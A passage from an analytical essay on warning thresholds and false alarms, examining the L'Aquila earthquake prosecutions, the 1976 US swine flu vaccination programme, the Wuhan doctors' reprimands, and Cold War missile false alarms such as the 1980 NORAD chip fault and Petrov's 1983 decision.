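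No conviction for failing to warn survived. De Bernardinis, the only person punished in the end, had told the public there was no danger. This outcome is easier to defend than the first verdict, because he had claimed more certainty than anyone had.

The appeal court's account of the science is harder to accept. It relied partly on testimony that only 0.1 to 0.3 percent of Italian swarms in the previous 30 years had come before an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more. None of the 23 swarms in the Abruzzo region in the twentieth century, eight of them near L'Aquila, had led to a strong earthquake. But the chance of a strong earthquake during a swarm can be very small and still be many times the usual chance. The court also held that scientists had begun to take the triggering of large earthquakes by small ones seriously only after L'Aquila. Yet in 1989 seismologists had published a method for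 estimating the chance that a larger shock will follow a smaller one. When the commission met, the geophysics institute was already testing a model of this kind, although Warner Marzocchi, its chief scientist, told Physics World that his team did not yet trust it enough to issue a forecast.

### Whether Giuliani was right

The earthquake was centred near L'Aquila, not Sulmona, where Giuliani had predicted one, and it came about a week after his warning, at the very edge of the period he had given. Anyone who had fled from Sulmona to L'Aquila would have been moving towards the danger. Some people remember him as the man who predicted the earthquake because it came soon after his warning, but the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting interviewed him and found no evidence that he had given the authorities a valid prediction.

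Even an accurate prediction would have been weak evidence for his method. If the chance of a large earthquake during a swarm is 1 percent a week, someone with no instruments who predicts one every week for ten weeks has almost a 10 percent chance of being right once. Mora complains that the press celebrated the apparent success and forgot the failures.

To test a precursor, researchers have to count all four outcomes in the signal detection table, but Di Bucci and colleagues suggest that people mostly remember the earthquakes that followed a signal. Mora notes many radon anomalies without an earthquake and many earthquakes without an anomaly. If anomalies are just as common when no earthquake is coming as when one is, the likelihood ratio is 1, and an anomaly should not change the estimated probability of an earthquake. The international commission reviewed research on radon, groundwater,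 animal behaviour and other proposed precursors and found that none had yet produced a successful method of short-term prediction.

Giuliani had also recorded large radon anomalies one or two days before a 2002 earthquake that killed 30 people, but it was about 200 km away and he could not tell where the danger was. A signal that could apply to any place within 200 km will match some earthquake by chance more often than one that identifies a particular town.

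Giuliani was right that there was reason to worry in March 2009, but the reason was the shocks, not the radon. A sincere mistake about an unproven method still seems a poor reason for a criminal case, especially when officials could have responded by explaining what was known.

The threat of prosecution may also have suppressed a warning. Giuliani later claimed that he had taken his family out of their house on the night of 5 April because his radon readings were rising. If he did, the risk of another complaint gave him an obvious reason not to tell the neighbours. Nobody can confirm his account. His method had no proven value, so a warning would have been right only by luck, but it might still have saved lives.

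### Whether to evacuate the city

Jordan estimates that the swarm had raised the probability of a large earthquake perhaps 100-fold above its long-term average. Even so, he told Physics World, the chance was no more than about 1 percent for the week beginning 31 March. These figures imply a normal chance of roughly 0.01 percent a week, or one large earthquake about every 190 years. An alarm on 31 March would have been false at least 99 times out of 100.

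A rough check gives a lower figure. *Time-Dependent Risk Estimation and Cost-Benefit Analysis for Mitigation Actions* (van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi, 2009) gives a 2 to 5 percent chance that a moderate earthquake will be followed by another at least as large. Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, so only about one in a hundred of these later shocks should be two units larger than the first. That implies a chance of only 0.02 to 0.05 percent that a single magnitude 4 shock will be followed by one of magnitude 6. The swarm's many shocks would raise the total, but 1 percent still looks like an upper limit.

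Whether a 1 percent probability would have justified an evacuation depends on what the evacuation would have cost and how many people it would have saved. The same three researchers studied this question for L'Aquila in *When are mitigation actions warranted* (van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi, 2010). They combined the changing probability of strong shaking with an estimate of the resulting losses, and compared the expected benefit of an action with its cost. They concluded that evacuation is rarely worth its cost, and that future measures should concentrate on the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil.

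To see why, suppose for illustration that a night away from home costs €50 per person and that the authorities are willing to spend €3 million to save one life. L'Aquila had about 70,000 inhabitants, so emptying the city for a week would cost €24.5 million. If the earthquake came that week and the evacuation saved all 309 people who died, the benefit would be €927 million. The threshold for evacuating is the cost divided by the benefit, as it was for the impala, or about 2.6 percent. If the chance of an earthquake that week were 1 percent, evacuating would do more harm than good on average.

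For people in buildings ten times as dangerous as the average, the threshold is about 0.26 percent, so they should leave. The answer for the whole city is less certain than it looks, because the general threshold falls to about 0.9 percent, close to Jordan's estimate, if three times as many people would have died had the smaller shocks not driven people outdoors.

An evacuation also has to end. Di Bucci and colleagues ask how long 70,000 people should stay away, and who would pay for the losses if nothing happened. If the authorities had evacuated the city when the swarm intensified in January, residents might well have gone home before the earthquake came about three months later.

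Keeping the city open was therefore probably right, despite the deaths. But the authorities could have kept it open without telling people they were safe. They could have encouraged anyone in a fragile house to sleep in the car after a frightening shock, which would have been a small inconvenience.

### Publishing the probability

The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting recommended that Italy regularly publish the probability of a large earthquake. It distinguished a prediction, which states that an earthquake will or will not happen in a given place and period, from a forecast, which gives a probability between zero and one. At least as the public understood them, Giuliani and De Bernardinis had both made predictions.

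Under this arrangement, scientists estimate the probability of an earthquake and civil authorities decide how to respond. The authorities weigh costs and benefits to set thresholds for action in advance, so they don't have to make policy during an emergency. They also publish forecasts in quiet periods so that people learn what probabilities are normal, and scientists keep testing the models against the earthquakes that occur.

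If the scientists had forecast a 1 percent chance of an earthquake in 2009, neither an earthquake nor a quiet week would have shown that they were wrong, although outcome bias might still have led people to say so. They could also have rejected Giuliani's method without denying the danger.

People cannot work out what to do from a published probability alone, however. Di Bucci and colleagues warn that people who focus on a 1 percent chance tend to treat it as a much larger one. They also argue that politicians avoid deciding how much earthquake risk is acceptable, because the answer implies accepting some deaths, and that after a disaster the public blames the experts instead. So publishing the odds helps only if somebody has taken responsibility for acting on them. They are less convincing when they equate asking for an assessment of the risk at that moment with asking for a prediction.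 A doctor can say that a patient's risk of a heart attack has doubled without predicting one, and seismologists can do the same for a city's earthquake risk.

The commission admitted that no one had convincingly shown the benefit of short-term forecasts over ordinary long-term hazard maps. None of the six countries it surveyed had a full national system, although Italian scientists had described Italy's first official system by 2014. Azarbakht and Douglas (2022) note that the chance of a severe earthquake often stays below 1 percent a day even in a crisis, and that researchers had not yet produced a comprehensive framework for deciding how to act on such low probabilities.

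### Garfagnana in 1985 and 2013

In 1985 Boschi reported that strong shocks were possible in Garfagnana, a mountainous district of Tuscany, and Giuseppe Zamberletti, then head of civil protection, had 100,000 people leave their homes. No earthquake came. According to Blitz Quotidiano, critics attacked Boschi for the false alarm, and Zamberletti was accused of *procurato allarme*, the offence later alleged against Giuliani. This may mean that he was formally investigated or only that he was publicly criticised. Either way, officials in 2009 had a precedent for getting into trouble by evacuating people. There is no evidence that Boschi was thinking of it at the meeting in L'Aquila.

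After the convictions of October 2012, officials faced more personal risk from saying too little than from saying too much. On 31 January 2013, after a week of small tremors, the Civil Protection Department warned mayors in Garfagnana that strong shocks were possible. The mayor of Castelnuovo received the message at 9 p.m., according to a timeline in Barga News (2013). By 10:19 he was advising residents on Twitter to sleep away from home, and he then decided to evacuate the historic centre. The night passed without tremors. The department later stressed that the mayors had made the decision.

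Franco Gabrielli, who had succeeded Bertolaso, called the episode the "poisoned fruit" of the L'Aquila sentence. His spokeswoman said that scientists who put a risk between zero and 40 percent would now report 40, even if they believed it was closer to zero. BBC News' *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* (2013) reported that Italian authorities were issuing evacuation orders much more readily than before. This evidence comes mostly from people who disliked the verdict, and fresh memories of 309 deaths would have made officials more cautious even without a trial. Still, the timing fits the idea of a private threshold, the probability above which warning is in an adviser's own interest. If an adviser loses 10 by raising a false alarm and 1,000 by keeping quiet before a disaster, and gets no reward for being right, that threshold is about 1 percent. In the L'Aquila example, an evacuation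 was worthwhile only above 2.6 percent.

Some people wanted the old penalty back as well. In a leaflet about the alert, the firefighters' union USB asked why nobody was reporting the head of civil protection for *procurato allarme*. Suppose prosecutors had agreed, and the adviser's penalty for a false alarm had also risen to 1,000. The private threshold would return to 50 percent, where it was when both penalties were 10, but the adviser would lose a hundred times as much for either mistake, so the safest choice would be not to advise at all. The Major Risks Commission's leading members resigned in protest after the 2012 verdict, saying they could no longer work calmly and effectively for the state. They withdrew their resignations a few days later because another swarm was shaking southern Italy and the government needed their advice.

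## Epidemic warnings: swine flu in 1976 and Wuhan in 2020

A false epidemic warning can be expensive, like a false earthquake warning, but it can also lead to needless vaccinations that injure people. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against an influenza pandemic that did not arrive, and several hundred developed a paralysing illness. The official who had pressed for the programme lost his post soon afterwards. In Wuhan in early 2020, police reprimanded doctors for warning of a real epidemic.

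### Thirteen soldiers at Fort Dix

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army training base in New Jersey, began falling ill. Most of those with influenza had that winter's ordinary strain, A/Victoria, but five samples contained a strain that normally infects pigs. One came from a soldier who died on 4 February. Gaydos, Top and colleagues (2006), in *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*, describe how army researchers tested stored blood for antibodies to find more cases. They identified 13 soldiers hospitalised or killed by the new strain and estimated it had infected about 230 recruits. The last of the 13 entered hospital on 9 February, and nobody isolated the strain outside the base.

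The 1976 virus resembled the one thought to have caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about half a million Americans, and few people under 50 were likely to have any immunity to it. Many specialists believed that pandemics came roughly every eleven years, which made the next one due by about 1979. Walter Dowdle, who ran the laboratory that identified the virus, has since rejected this theory. In *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, Dowdle (2006) points out that the four recognised pandemics from 1890 to 1968 came 28, 39 and 11 years apart.

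David Sencer, director of the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC), presented the findings to a committee of outside advisers on 10 March. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a study by Neustadt and Fineberg that the next administration commissioned, reports that most members privately thought the chance of a pandemic was between 2 and 20 percent. They did not discuss these figures at the meeting.

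The danger seemed to grow as the warning passed upwards. Sencer's memorandum of 13 March called widespread swine flu in the coming winter a "strong possibility". David Mathews, the secretary of health, education and welfare, asked what the probability was and was told it was unknown. He took this to mean it was above zero, and thought that was enough to require action. That same day he wrote to the White House budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans.

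On 24 March, President Gerald Ford asked a room of scientists and health officials whether anyone objected to vaccinating the whole population. Nobody spoke, and nobody came when he offered to hear doubts privately in his office. One expert later regretted not telling him to wait until they were sure the threat was real. Many of those present thought Ford had already decided, so they had little reason to expect an objection to change anything. Ford announced the programme that afternoon, and Congress provided $135 million.

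### From the first doubts to the halt

Russell Alexander, a member of the advisory committee, asked in March what evidence would make the government store the vaccine instead of using it. Sencer, who chaired the meeting, did not pursue the question. The question came up again in June, when there had been no second outbreak and trials had shown that a single dose protected children poorly. Albert Sabin, who developed one of the polio vaccines and had stood beside Ford at the announcement, now wanted to store the vaccine and train volunteers who could vaccinate a whole area within a day or two if the virus reappeared.

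Sencer's staff answered that a pandemic could spread across the country in less than two months, while vaccinating everyone would take two or three months and each injection would need another two weeks to work. Most of the advisers agreed.

The manufacturers then created a stockpile by accident. Insurers refused to cover them against lawsuits, so they would not bottle the vaccine, and by late July 100 million doses were stored in bulk. Congress was reluctant to help until early August, when a deadly respiratory disease broke out among people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. For a few days the disease looked as though it might be swine flu. The CDC ruled that out on 5 August, but the scare had moved Congress to act. Within a week it passed a law under which people would bring any claims against the government, which allowed the vaccination programme to go ahead.

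Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three elderly people with heart conditions died shortly after being vaccinated at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended their programmes. The CDC explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people in their early seventies die each day, so some deaths were bound to follow an injection by coincidence. The explanation was correct, but officials would have been more convincing if they had given it beforehand.

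In late November a Minnesota doctor reported that a patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that is usually temporary but can kill, after a flu injection. Denton Peterson, the state's immunisation officer, telephoned the CDC, where a doctor showed no interest in a single case. Peterson searched the medical literature and found earlier reports of the same complication. Within a week he had three more cases, one fatal, and he called again. By then the CDC was also hearing of cases in Alabama, and it surveyed neurologists in eleven states. The head of its surveillance centre had expected some neurological side effects, but nobody had decided in advance how many would justify stopping the programme. The government suspended it on 16 December, and mass vaccination never resumed.

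The CDC's early figures put the risk of the syndrome after vaccination at about 1 in 105,000, eleven times the risk without vaccination, and the risk of death at 1 in 2 million. For 40 million people, that comes to about 380 cases and 20 deaths. The Los Angeles Times' *Swine flu ‘debacle’ of 1976 is recalled* (2009) gives higher totals of more than 500 cases and 25 deaths.

### Making a vaccine and deciding to use it

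Sencer's memorandum presented a single choice, "go or no go", to be made within two weeks. That deadline applied only to manufacture. The companies grew vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, after which they could not have resumed production for months. The government could have ordered the vaccine in March and decided later whether to inject it.

This is the main criticism in *Reflections*, the chapter in which Neustadt and Fineberg draw their lessons. They think Sencer should have named a trigger for vaccination in advance, such as a second outbreak of a given size. They also object that the programme had no proper review points. Sencer replied that officials had reviewed it in June, July and December. But nobody had written down the assumptions behind the original decision, so the reviewers had nothing to check against events. Ford had heard in March that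 a pandemic was possible, which was still true in July. If he had heard a probability, such as 10 percent, he could have asked whether it had changed.

Thirty years later, Sencer and Donald Millar, who had managed the programme, defended it in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They write that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact, and that health officials need "personal courage" to take such risks. If the virus had spread, they argue, the protection would have far outweighed the small risk of paralysis. Edwin Kilbourne, the virologist who had publicly predicted a pandemic in February 1976, also stands by immediate vaccination in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. Sencer and Millar concede that the decision to start vaccinating on the evidence of Fort Dix alone deserves serious debate, and that a programme announced by a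 president is harder to stop. Their claim that the CDC deliberately played down 1918 is less convincing, because the second fact listed in Sencer's memorandum was that the virus was related to the one blamed for 450,000 American deaths.

If the vaccine has already been made, the two sides can be compared roughly by the deaths each choice would cause. Vaccinating at once would kill about 20 people whether or not a pandemic came. Storing the vaccine would cause no deaths without a pandemic, but in a pandemic some people would die because they were vaccinated too late. If there were 10,000 such deaths, vaccinating at once would be better whenever the chance of a pandemic was above about 0.2 percent. The experts' lowest private estimate was ten times that. Counting only deaths, Sencer's preference for early vaccination was reasonable in March, and would have been even if he had known about the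 side effect.

The case for vaccination weakened as the months passed. Dowdle reports that by the time of the World Health Organization (WHO) meeting on the virus in April, nobody had found further spread, and Fort Dix was beginning to look like an isolated event. Fifteen experts surveyed that spring put the chance of further outbreaks at 10 percent and expected any epidemic to be more like those of 1957 and 1968 than that of 1918. By October the southern hemisphere had gone through a winter without an outbreak. If the chance of a pandemic had by then fallen below 0.2 percent, the injections were doing more harm than good. It may not have fallen that far, but officials could not tell because they had never stated a probability.

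Storing the vaccine would have saved little money, at most $34 million of Sencer's $134 million budget, because the other $100 million was for the vaccine itself. But it would have prevented nearly all the cases of paralysis, along with the Pittsburgh scare.

It is harder to say whether a stockpile could have worked in a real pandemic. The programme vaccinated 6.4 million people in the second week of November, near its peak. At that rate, vaccinating the 150 million people CDC specialists thought they might reach would have taken more than five months. A visible epidemic would presumably have brought out more volunteers and patients, and one sceptical state commissioner claimed he could have vaccinated his whole state in six weeks. Sabin was probably too optimistic in allowing a day or two for each area, as was the CDC in assuming in March that it could reach nearly everyone before winter.

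### Why Sencer lost his post

Joseph Califano, the health secretary in Jimmy Carter's new administration, decided at the end of January 1977 to replace Sencer. According to Neustadt and Fineberg, Califano's department felt that more than ten years was too long for anyone to run the CDC, that swine flu had made Sencer less effective, and that a change of government was a good time for a change of director. Califano does not seem to have been punishing everyone who had supported the programme, since he later gave the job to William Foege, who had argued alongside Sencer against stockpiling.

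The public got a different impression. The news leaked on 7 February during a televised meeting about flu vaccine, and reporters watched Califano take Sencer aside. They assumed Califano had fired him on the spot over swine flu. A leading epidemiologist said that Sencer was "canned for doing his job". Other health officials could only go by what they saw, and it looked to many of them as if Sencer had lost his post over a false alarm.

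In March 1976, however, staying silent had seemed to Sencer and Mathews a greater personal risk than speaking up, so even a very small chance of a pandemic was enough for them to warn. A colleague had warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. Mathews believed no politician could face the voters after a pandemic and explain that a 2 or 5 percent chance had seemed too small to spend money on.

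Arguing for delay probably took more courage. Martin Goldfield, New Jersey's chief epidemiologist, whose laboratory had found the first unidentified samples, told television reporters in April that vaccinating everybody might be as dangerous as doing nothing. He exaggerated, predicting that about 15 percent of the population would suffer a disabling reaction. But a senior colleague who agreed with much of what he said told him he was wrong to say it in public once the decision had been made, and two years later the profession had still not forgiven him.

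### The Wuhan doctors

On 30 December 2019, Ai Fen, the head of the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, received a laboratory report on a patient with pneumonia. The report listed the SARS coronavirus, which had caused an epidemic that killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003. She circled the virus's name and sent a photograph of the report to another doctor, and the image spread quickly.

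That evening Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the same hospital, told a private chat group of former medical classmates that there were seven confirmed cases of SARS from a local seafood market and that the patients were isolated at his hospital. He soon added that the virus was a coronavirus whose exact type was still being determined. He asked his classmates to warn their families but not to pass the message on. Someone shared it anyway, and screenshots showing his name circulated across the city. Xie Linka, a cancer doctor at another hospital, sent colleagues a similar warning and told them to keep away from the market.

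On 1 January the Wuhan police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours, and state television repeated the announcement nationwide. Officials at Ai's hospital reprimanded her the next day. On 3 January the police summoned Li and had him sign a letter saying that he had made untrue statements and seriously disturbed public order. He went back to work, caught the virus and died of it on 7 February.

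Li's first message called the disease SARS, which was literally wrong because it was a new disease caused by a related virus. A rule against false statements can therefore be used against someone who correctly warns of a danger but misidentifies it. China's Supreme People's Court made a similar point in a commentary in late January, suggesting that the public might have been better off believing the rumour. In March, investigators from the National Supervisory Commission, a state disciplinary body, found that the police had improperly reprimanded Li. The Wuhan police withdrew the reprimand and apologised to his family.

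### What the reprimands delayed

The reprimands did not delay the first public warning. Zhang Jixian, a lung specialist at another Wuhan hospital, had reported several unusual cases through official channels by 27 December, and the authorities later honoured her for it. On 31 December, three days before the police summoned Li, the city's health commission announced 27 cases of pneumonia and the WHO learned of them.

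The more damaging delay was in confirming that the disease spread from person to person. City officials said they had no clear evidence of this, and the government did not confirm it publicly until 20 January, three days before it closed off Wuhan. Punishing doctors could well have contributed to the delay, because doctors were among the first to see colleagues fall ill. Ai told a Chinese magazine in March that her hospital had forbidden her to talk about the disease and that she regretted obeying. Her account is the most direct evidence that a reprimand suppressed a warning, but it doesn't show how many days the country would have gained if she had spoken.

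Other causes would have delayed confirmation even if the police had left the doctors alone. Early criteria for counting a case relied heavily on a link to the market, which excluded people who had caught the disease from someone else. Tests were scarce. The city announced no new cases for more than a week in January, while local political assemblies were meeting, and the mayor later said he had needed permission from higher authorities to release information. The Associated Press reported in April 2020, from internal documents, that national health officials were privately preparing for a major epidemic by 14 January but did not warn the public for another six days. They did not need Li's warning to recognize the danger. Officials' desire to control what the public heard probably caused both the reprimands and much of the delay.

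Sencer also asked for much more than the Wuhan doctors did. Li wanted a few classmates and their families to be careful. Even weak evidence justified his message, because it would have done almost no harm if he was wrong. Sencer wanted to vaccinate the whole population, which needed better evidence, especially as the months went by. Outcome bias may help explain why people judged Sencer harshly, since by 1977 everyone knew that no pandemic had come. It cannot explain Li's punishment, because the police acted within four days, before anyone knew how the outbreak would develop. At that point, other doctors who heard about the punishment still had warnings to give.

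### Whether 1976 made later officials slower to warn

Neustadt and Fineberg predicted that the next time the CDC proposed something new in preventive medicine, people would accuse it of crying "wolf". There is little sign that this made health officials keep quiet. Richard Krause, who headed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases from 1976, faced criticism over both swine flu and AIDS. In *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, Krause (2006) writes that others perceived the response to swine flu as "too rapid" and the response to AIDS in 1981 as "too slow". He does not say that the first led to the second. AIDS was an unfamiliar disease with an unknown cause, which could also explain a slow start.

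The 2009 influenza pandemic is a better comparison, because it also began with a new swine virus. In 1976 the CDC held a press conference seven days after identifying the virus. In 2009 it identified the first American case on 15 April and published a report six days later, and the government declared a public health emergency on 26 April. The evidence was stronger in 2009, since people were already dying in Mexico, but officials were clearly not afraid to raise the alarm.

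They may have been more careful about how they did it. Sencer told the Los Angeles Times that he liked hearing them say, "We may change our minds". The same article quotes a man who intended to refuse any new vaccine because the threat of 1976 had been "baloney". His family had also refused the vaccine in 1976, before anyone knew that the alarm was false, so his refusal may not be an example of the cry-wolf effect.

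In May 2009 the American government ordered vaccine in bulk and postponed the decision on whether to use it, as Neustadt and Fineberg had recommended. Vaccination began in October. Much of the vaccine arrived too late for the autumn wave of infections because manufacturing was slow, and deciding in May to vaccinate everybody would not have sped up production.

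## Missile warning: when the false alarm is the greater danger

The false alarm over swine flu led to vaccinations that paralysed several hundred people. A government that fired nuclear missiles because of a false warning would kill millions and provoke a real attack on itself. Erring on the side of warning makes sense when a dam might fail, but it could be disastrous when the warning is of a missile attack.

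During the Cold War the people who watched for missiles also had very little time. A missile launched from Soviet territory would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine could arrive sooner. American satellites looked for the heat of rocket engines, and had to be so sensitive that many natural heat sources also set them off. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, describes three levels of conference call for dealing with these detections. Duty officers held more than 1,600 calls at the lowest level in 1979, only 78 of them about possible threats to North America. The second level brought in senior commanders and allowed precautions such as launching command aircraft. There were four such calls in 1979 and 1980. The third level brought in the president, and nobody had ever used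 it.

This arrangement sets a separate threshold of evidence for each response. Starting a bomber's engines uses some fuel and is easy to undo, so even a tiny chance of an attack can justify it. A missile can't be recalled, so launching one requires stronger evidence.

### A simulated attack on live screens

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a massive Soviet attack. It also appeared on screens at the Pentagon, its backup centre and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that, unlike earlier false warnings, this one matched the pattern officers expected of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos.

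Missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him on board. After six minutes, the satellites had still not confirmed any missiles. After eight, NORAD was confident there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

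Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, corrects this slightly. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation got into the live warning display in a way nobody could later reproduce. NORAD had already asked for a separate computer for such tests, but did not get one because of a lack of funds. Hart and Goldwater report that after the false alarms, officials approved a separate test facility in under two months, instead of the usual 12 to 18 months.

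Five weeks before the simulated attack, a radar on the west coast reported with high confidence that a submarine had fired a missile, which would land in the sea 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had in fact picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the 4 a.m. conference call about the alarm. In a memo to Brzezinski that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) wrote that the duty officer should technically have brought in Brzezinski, the defence secretary and the country's top general. The officers considered doing so but seem to have held off.

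### Stray twos

NORAD's computers constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. In the early hours of 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs what followed. At 2:25 a.m. the display at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes the duty controller had ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles and then 220 land-based ones, all of which had supposedly already landed.

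Officers at every command post decided within minutes that the data were wrong. No satellite or radar had detected a launch, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different posts saw different numbers. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter in a memorandum that sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's figures (U.S. Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980). Because the sensor readings were blank, officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning.

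Even so, the alarm lasted more than half an hour. The Pentagon's duty officer raised the conference to the second level, which set off further precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off about ten minutes after NORAD had judged the warning false. This was probably also the night Odom woke Brzezinski to tell him that 2,200 missiles were coming. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive placed this call in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better, because the November alarm came in the morning and stray twos would produce a number like 2,200.

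On 6 June, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings recurred. The bomber crews started their engines again, although the fault was by then well known. Brown had worried that repeated false alarms might cause people to ignore a real one. That did not happen here, because the duty officer had instructions to alert the crews at any sign of attack. Revised instructions later required the officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor readings before alerting the crews.

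Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had never been close to nuclear war, because people had evaluated the data correctly. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, was less reassuring, testifying in 1985 that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements can be right, since nobody came close to launching a missile, but the precautions went further than was justified when the sensors showed no missiles. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the incidents, argues that the same errors could have been much more dangerous during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles that night.

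Podvig sees no good reason for raising the conference to the second level. According to the senators, the duty officer did it to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat, but Podvig finds that explanation too generous. He thinks the officers gave a screen of random numbers too much weight because their checklists had no entry for a machine they did not trust. He expects such a situation to be harder to handle if an AI system produces the assessment, because calling the centre that runs it may not help if nobody there knows how the system reached its conclusion.

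NORAD also discovered that it had never been able to see what it sent to the other posts, so it added a display. It removed the missile count from the routine message. The repairs, including better test procedures and facilities, cost more than $16 million.

### Confirmation by independent sensors

Suppose a warning computer shows a false attack three times a year and would always show a real one, and the chance of a real surprise attack is 1 in 1,000 a year. When the computer shows an attack, the chance that it is real is about 1 in 3,000. Suppose also that a radar would miss 1 percent of real attacks and wrongly confirm 1 in 10,000 of the computer's false alarms. If the radar shows nothing, the chance of an attack falls to about 1 in 300,000. If it confirms the attack, the chance rises to 77 percent.

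The second figure depends on the two instruments having different weaknesses. American satellites detected heat and the radars detected solid objects, so whatever fooled one was unlikely to fool the other at the same time. The four command posts that saw the same attack in November 1979 were not independent in this way, because they had all received the same simulation, just as the NASA reviewers had all relied on one expert.

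### Petrov's night

The Soviet Union had its own warning satellites, and its leaders feared missing an attack. Yuri Andropov, chairman of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, said in a speech that from 1981 the agency's "main objective" was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike (National Security Archive, 2018). By 1983 Andropov was leading the country. On 1 September that year, Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people.

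Just after midnight on 26 September, computers at the satellite command centre near Moscow reported a missile launched from the United States, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer. He told the Sun Journal that about 120 officers and technicians looked up at his post, and that he shouted at them to get back to work. An alert had already gone automatically to the headquarters of the general staff, and Petrov had to tell his superiors whether it was real.

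Petrov decided in less than five minutes that the alarm was a malfunction. He had been trained to expect an American first strike with hundreds of missiles, and he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five. He also distrusted the system. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) reports that he spent most of his working time improving its software and that it had gone into service the year before without being fully ready. He also noticed that ground radar had not picked up any missiles, but this was weak evidence at first, because the radar could not detect missiles below the horizon and would have shown nothing for the first few minutes of a real attack.

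Petrov was right. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket engines, and the program that should have filtered out such reflections had failed. Engineers later used a satellite in a different orbit to check the readings, which gave the Soviet system some of the independent confirmation Petrov had lacked.

Petrov's superiors questioned him intensively. RFE/RL reports that they at first praised him and promised a reward, but he never received one. They reprimanded him for failing to keep the log properly and moved him to another post. According to an article by Forden, Podvig and Postol on armscontrol.ru, Petrov believed that the investigators wanted a scapegoat because they would rather blame human error than admit that the hardware had been rushed into service. He also thought that rewarding him would have meant punishing the influential people who had built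 it. He retired early but denied that he was forced out.

### Turning the threshold round

The warning threshold is C_false / (C_false + C_miss). For the dam, where a miss was 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold was about 0.1 percent. If a false alarm is instead ten times as bad as a miss, it rises to 91 percent.

Suppose that launching missiles on a false warning would kill 100 million people, including those killed by the other country's reply. In a real attack, suppose that waiting would lead to a million more deaths than launching at once. The second figure is much smaller because launching does not stop the missiles already on their way, and a country with submarines can still retaliate later. Launching would then be justified only if the probability of a real attack were above 99 percent. Even the 77 percent probability after radar confirmation would justify only precautions.

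Planners who want to be able to launch at once have a serious objection, which is that waiting may be more dangerous than these figures imply because an enemy who expects its victim to wait may be more tempted to attack. But this does not justify a low threshold. Even if waiting during a real attack were as bad as launching at nothing, the threshold would be 50 percent, 500 times the threshold for the dam. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, also thought that American safeguards grew weaker in the late 1970s, when war plans began to include launching while an attack was still under way.

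Petrov's own incentives favoured passing the alarm on. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he says that nobody would have objected if he had reported an attack to his superiors. His personal penalty for a false alarm was therefore close to zero, and so was his private threshold, so it was in his interest to confirm almost any alarm. This is the opposite of the pressure on an engineer who doubts a seal, who is pushed to say too little.

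Moral courage, in the sense of accepting danger for the sake of a principle, can therefore involve withholding an alarm as well as raising one. Petrov needed it to withhold his confirmation, since he was not certain the alarm was false and would have been responsible if the missiles had been real. In a 2004 interview quoted in Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, he said that "foreigners tend to exaggerate my heroism" and that he had been in the right place at the right moment. Perhaps much of what people admire as courage was good technical judgement, but he still had to act on that judgement.

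### Whether Petrov prevented a war

Podvig argues that Soviet forces were built to absorb an attack and retaliate with the missiles and submarines that survived. He disputes the usual assumption in the many accounts that call Petrov the man who saved the world, which is that the Soviet Union would have launched its missiles as soon as its satellites reported an attack. Petrov could not launch anything himself. The decision belonged to the country's leaders, who might have waited for radar confirmation or for the first explosions.

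Blair thought that leaders told of an attack under way, with only a couple of minutes to decide, would have chosen to retaliate. Forden, Podvig and Postol say it is unclear what the arrangements for authorising a launch were at that time. The evidence therefore does not support the claim that Petrov's decision alone prevented a war. It also does not show that confirming the alarm would have been harmless, especially when leaders already expected an American attack.

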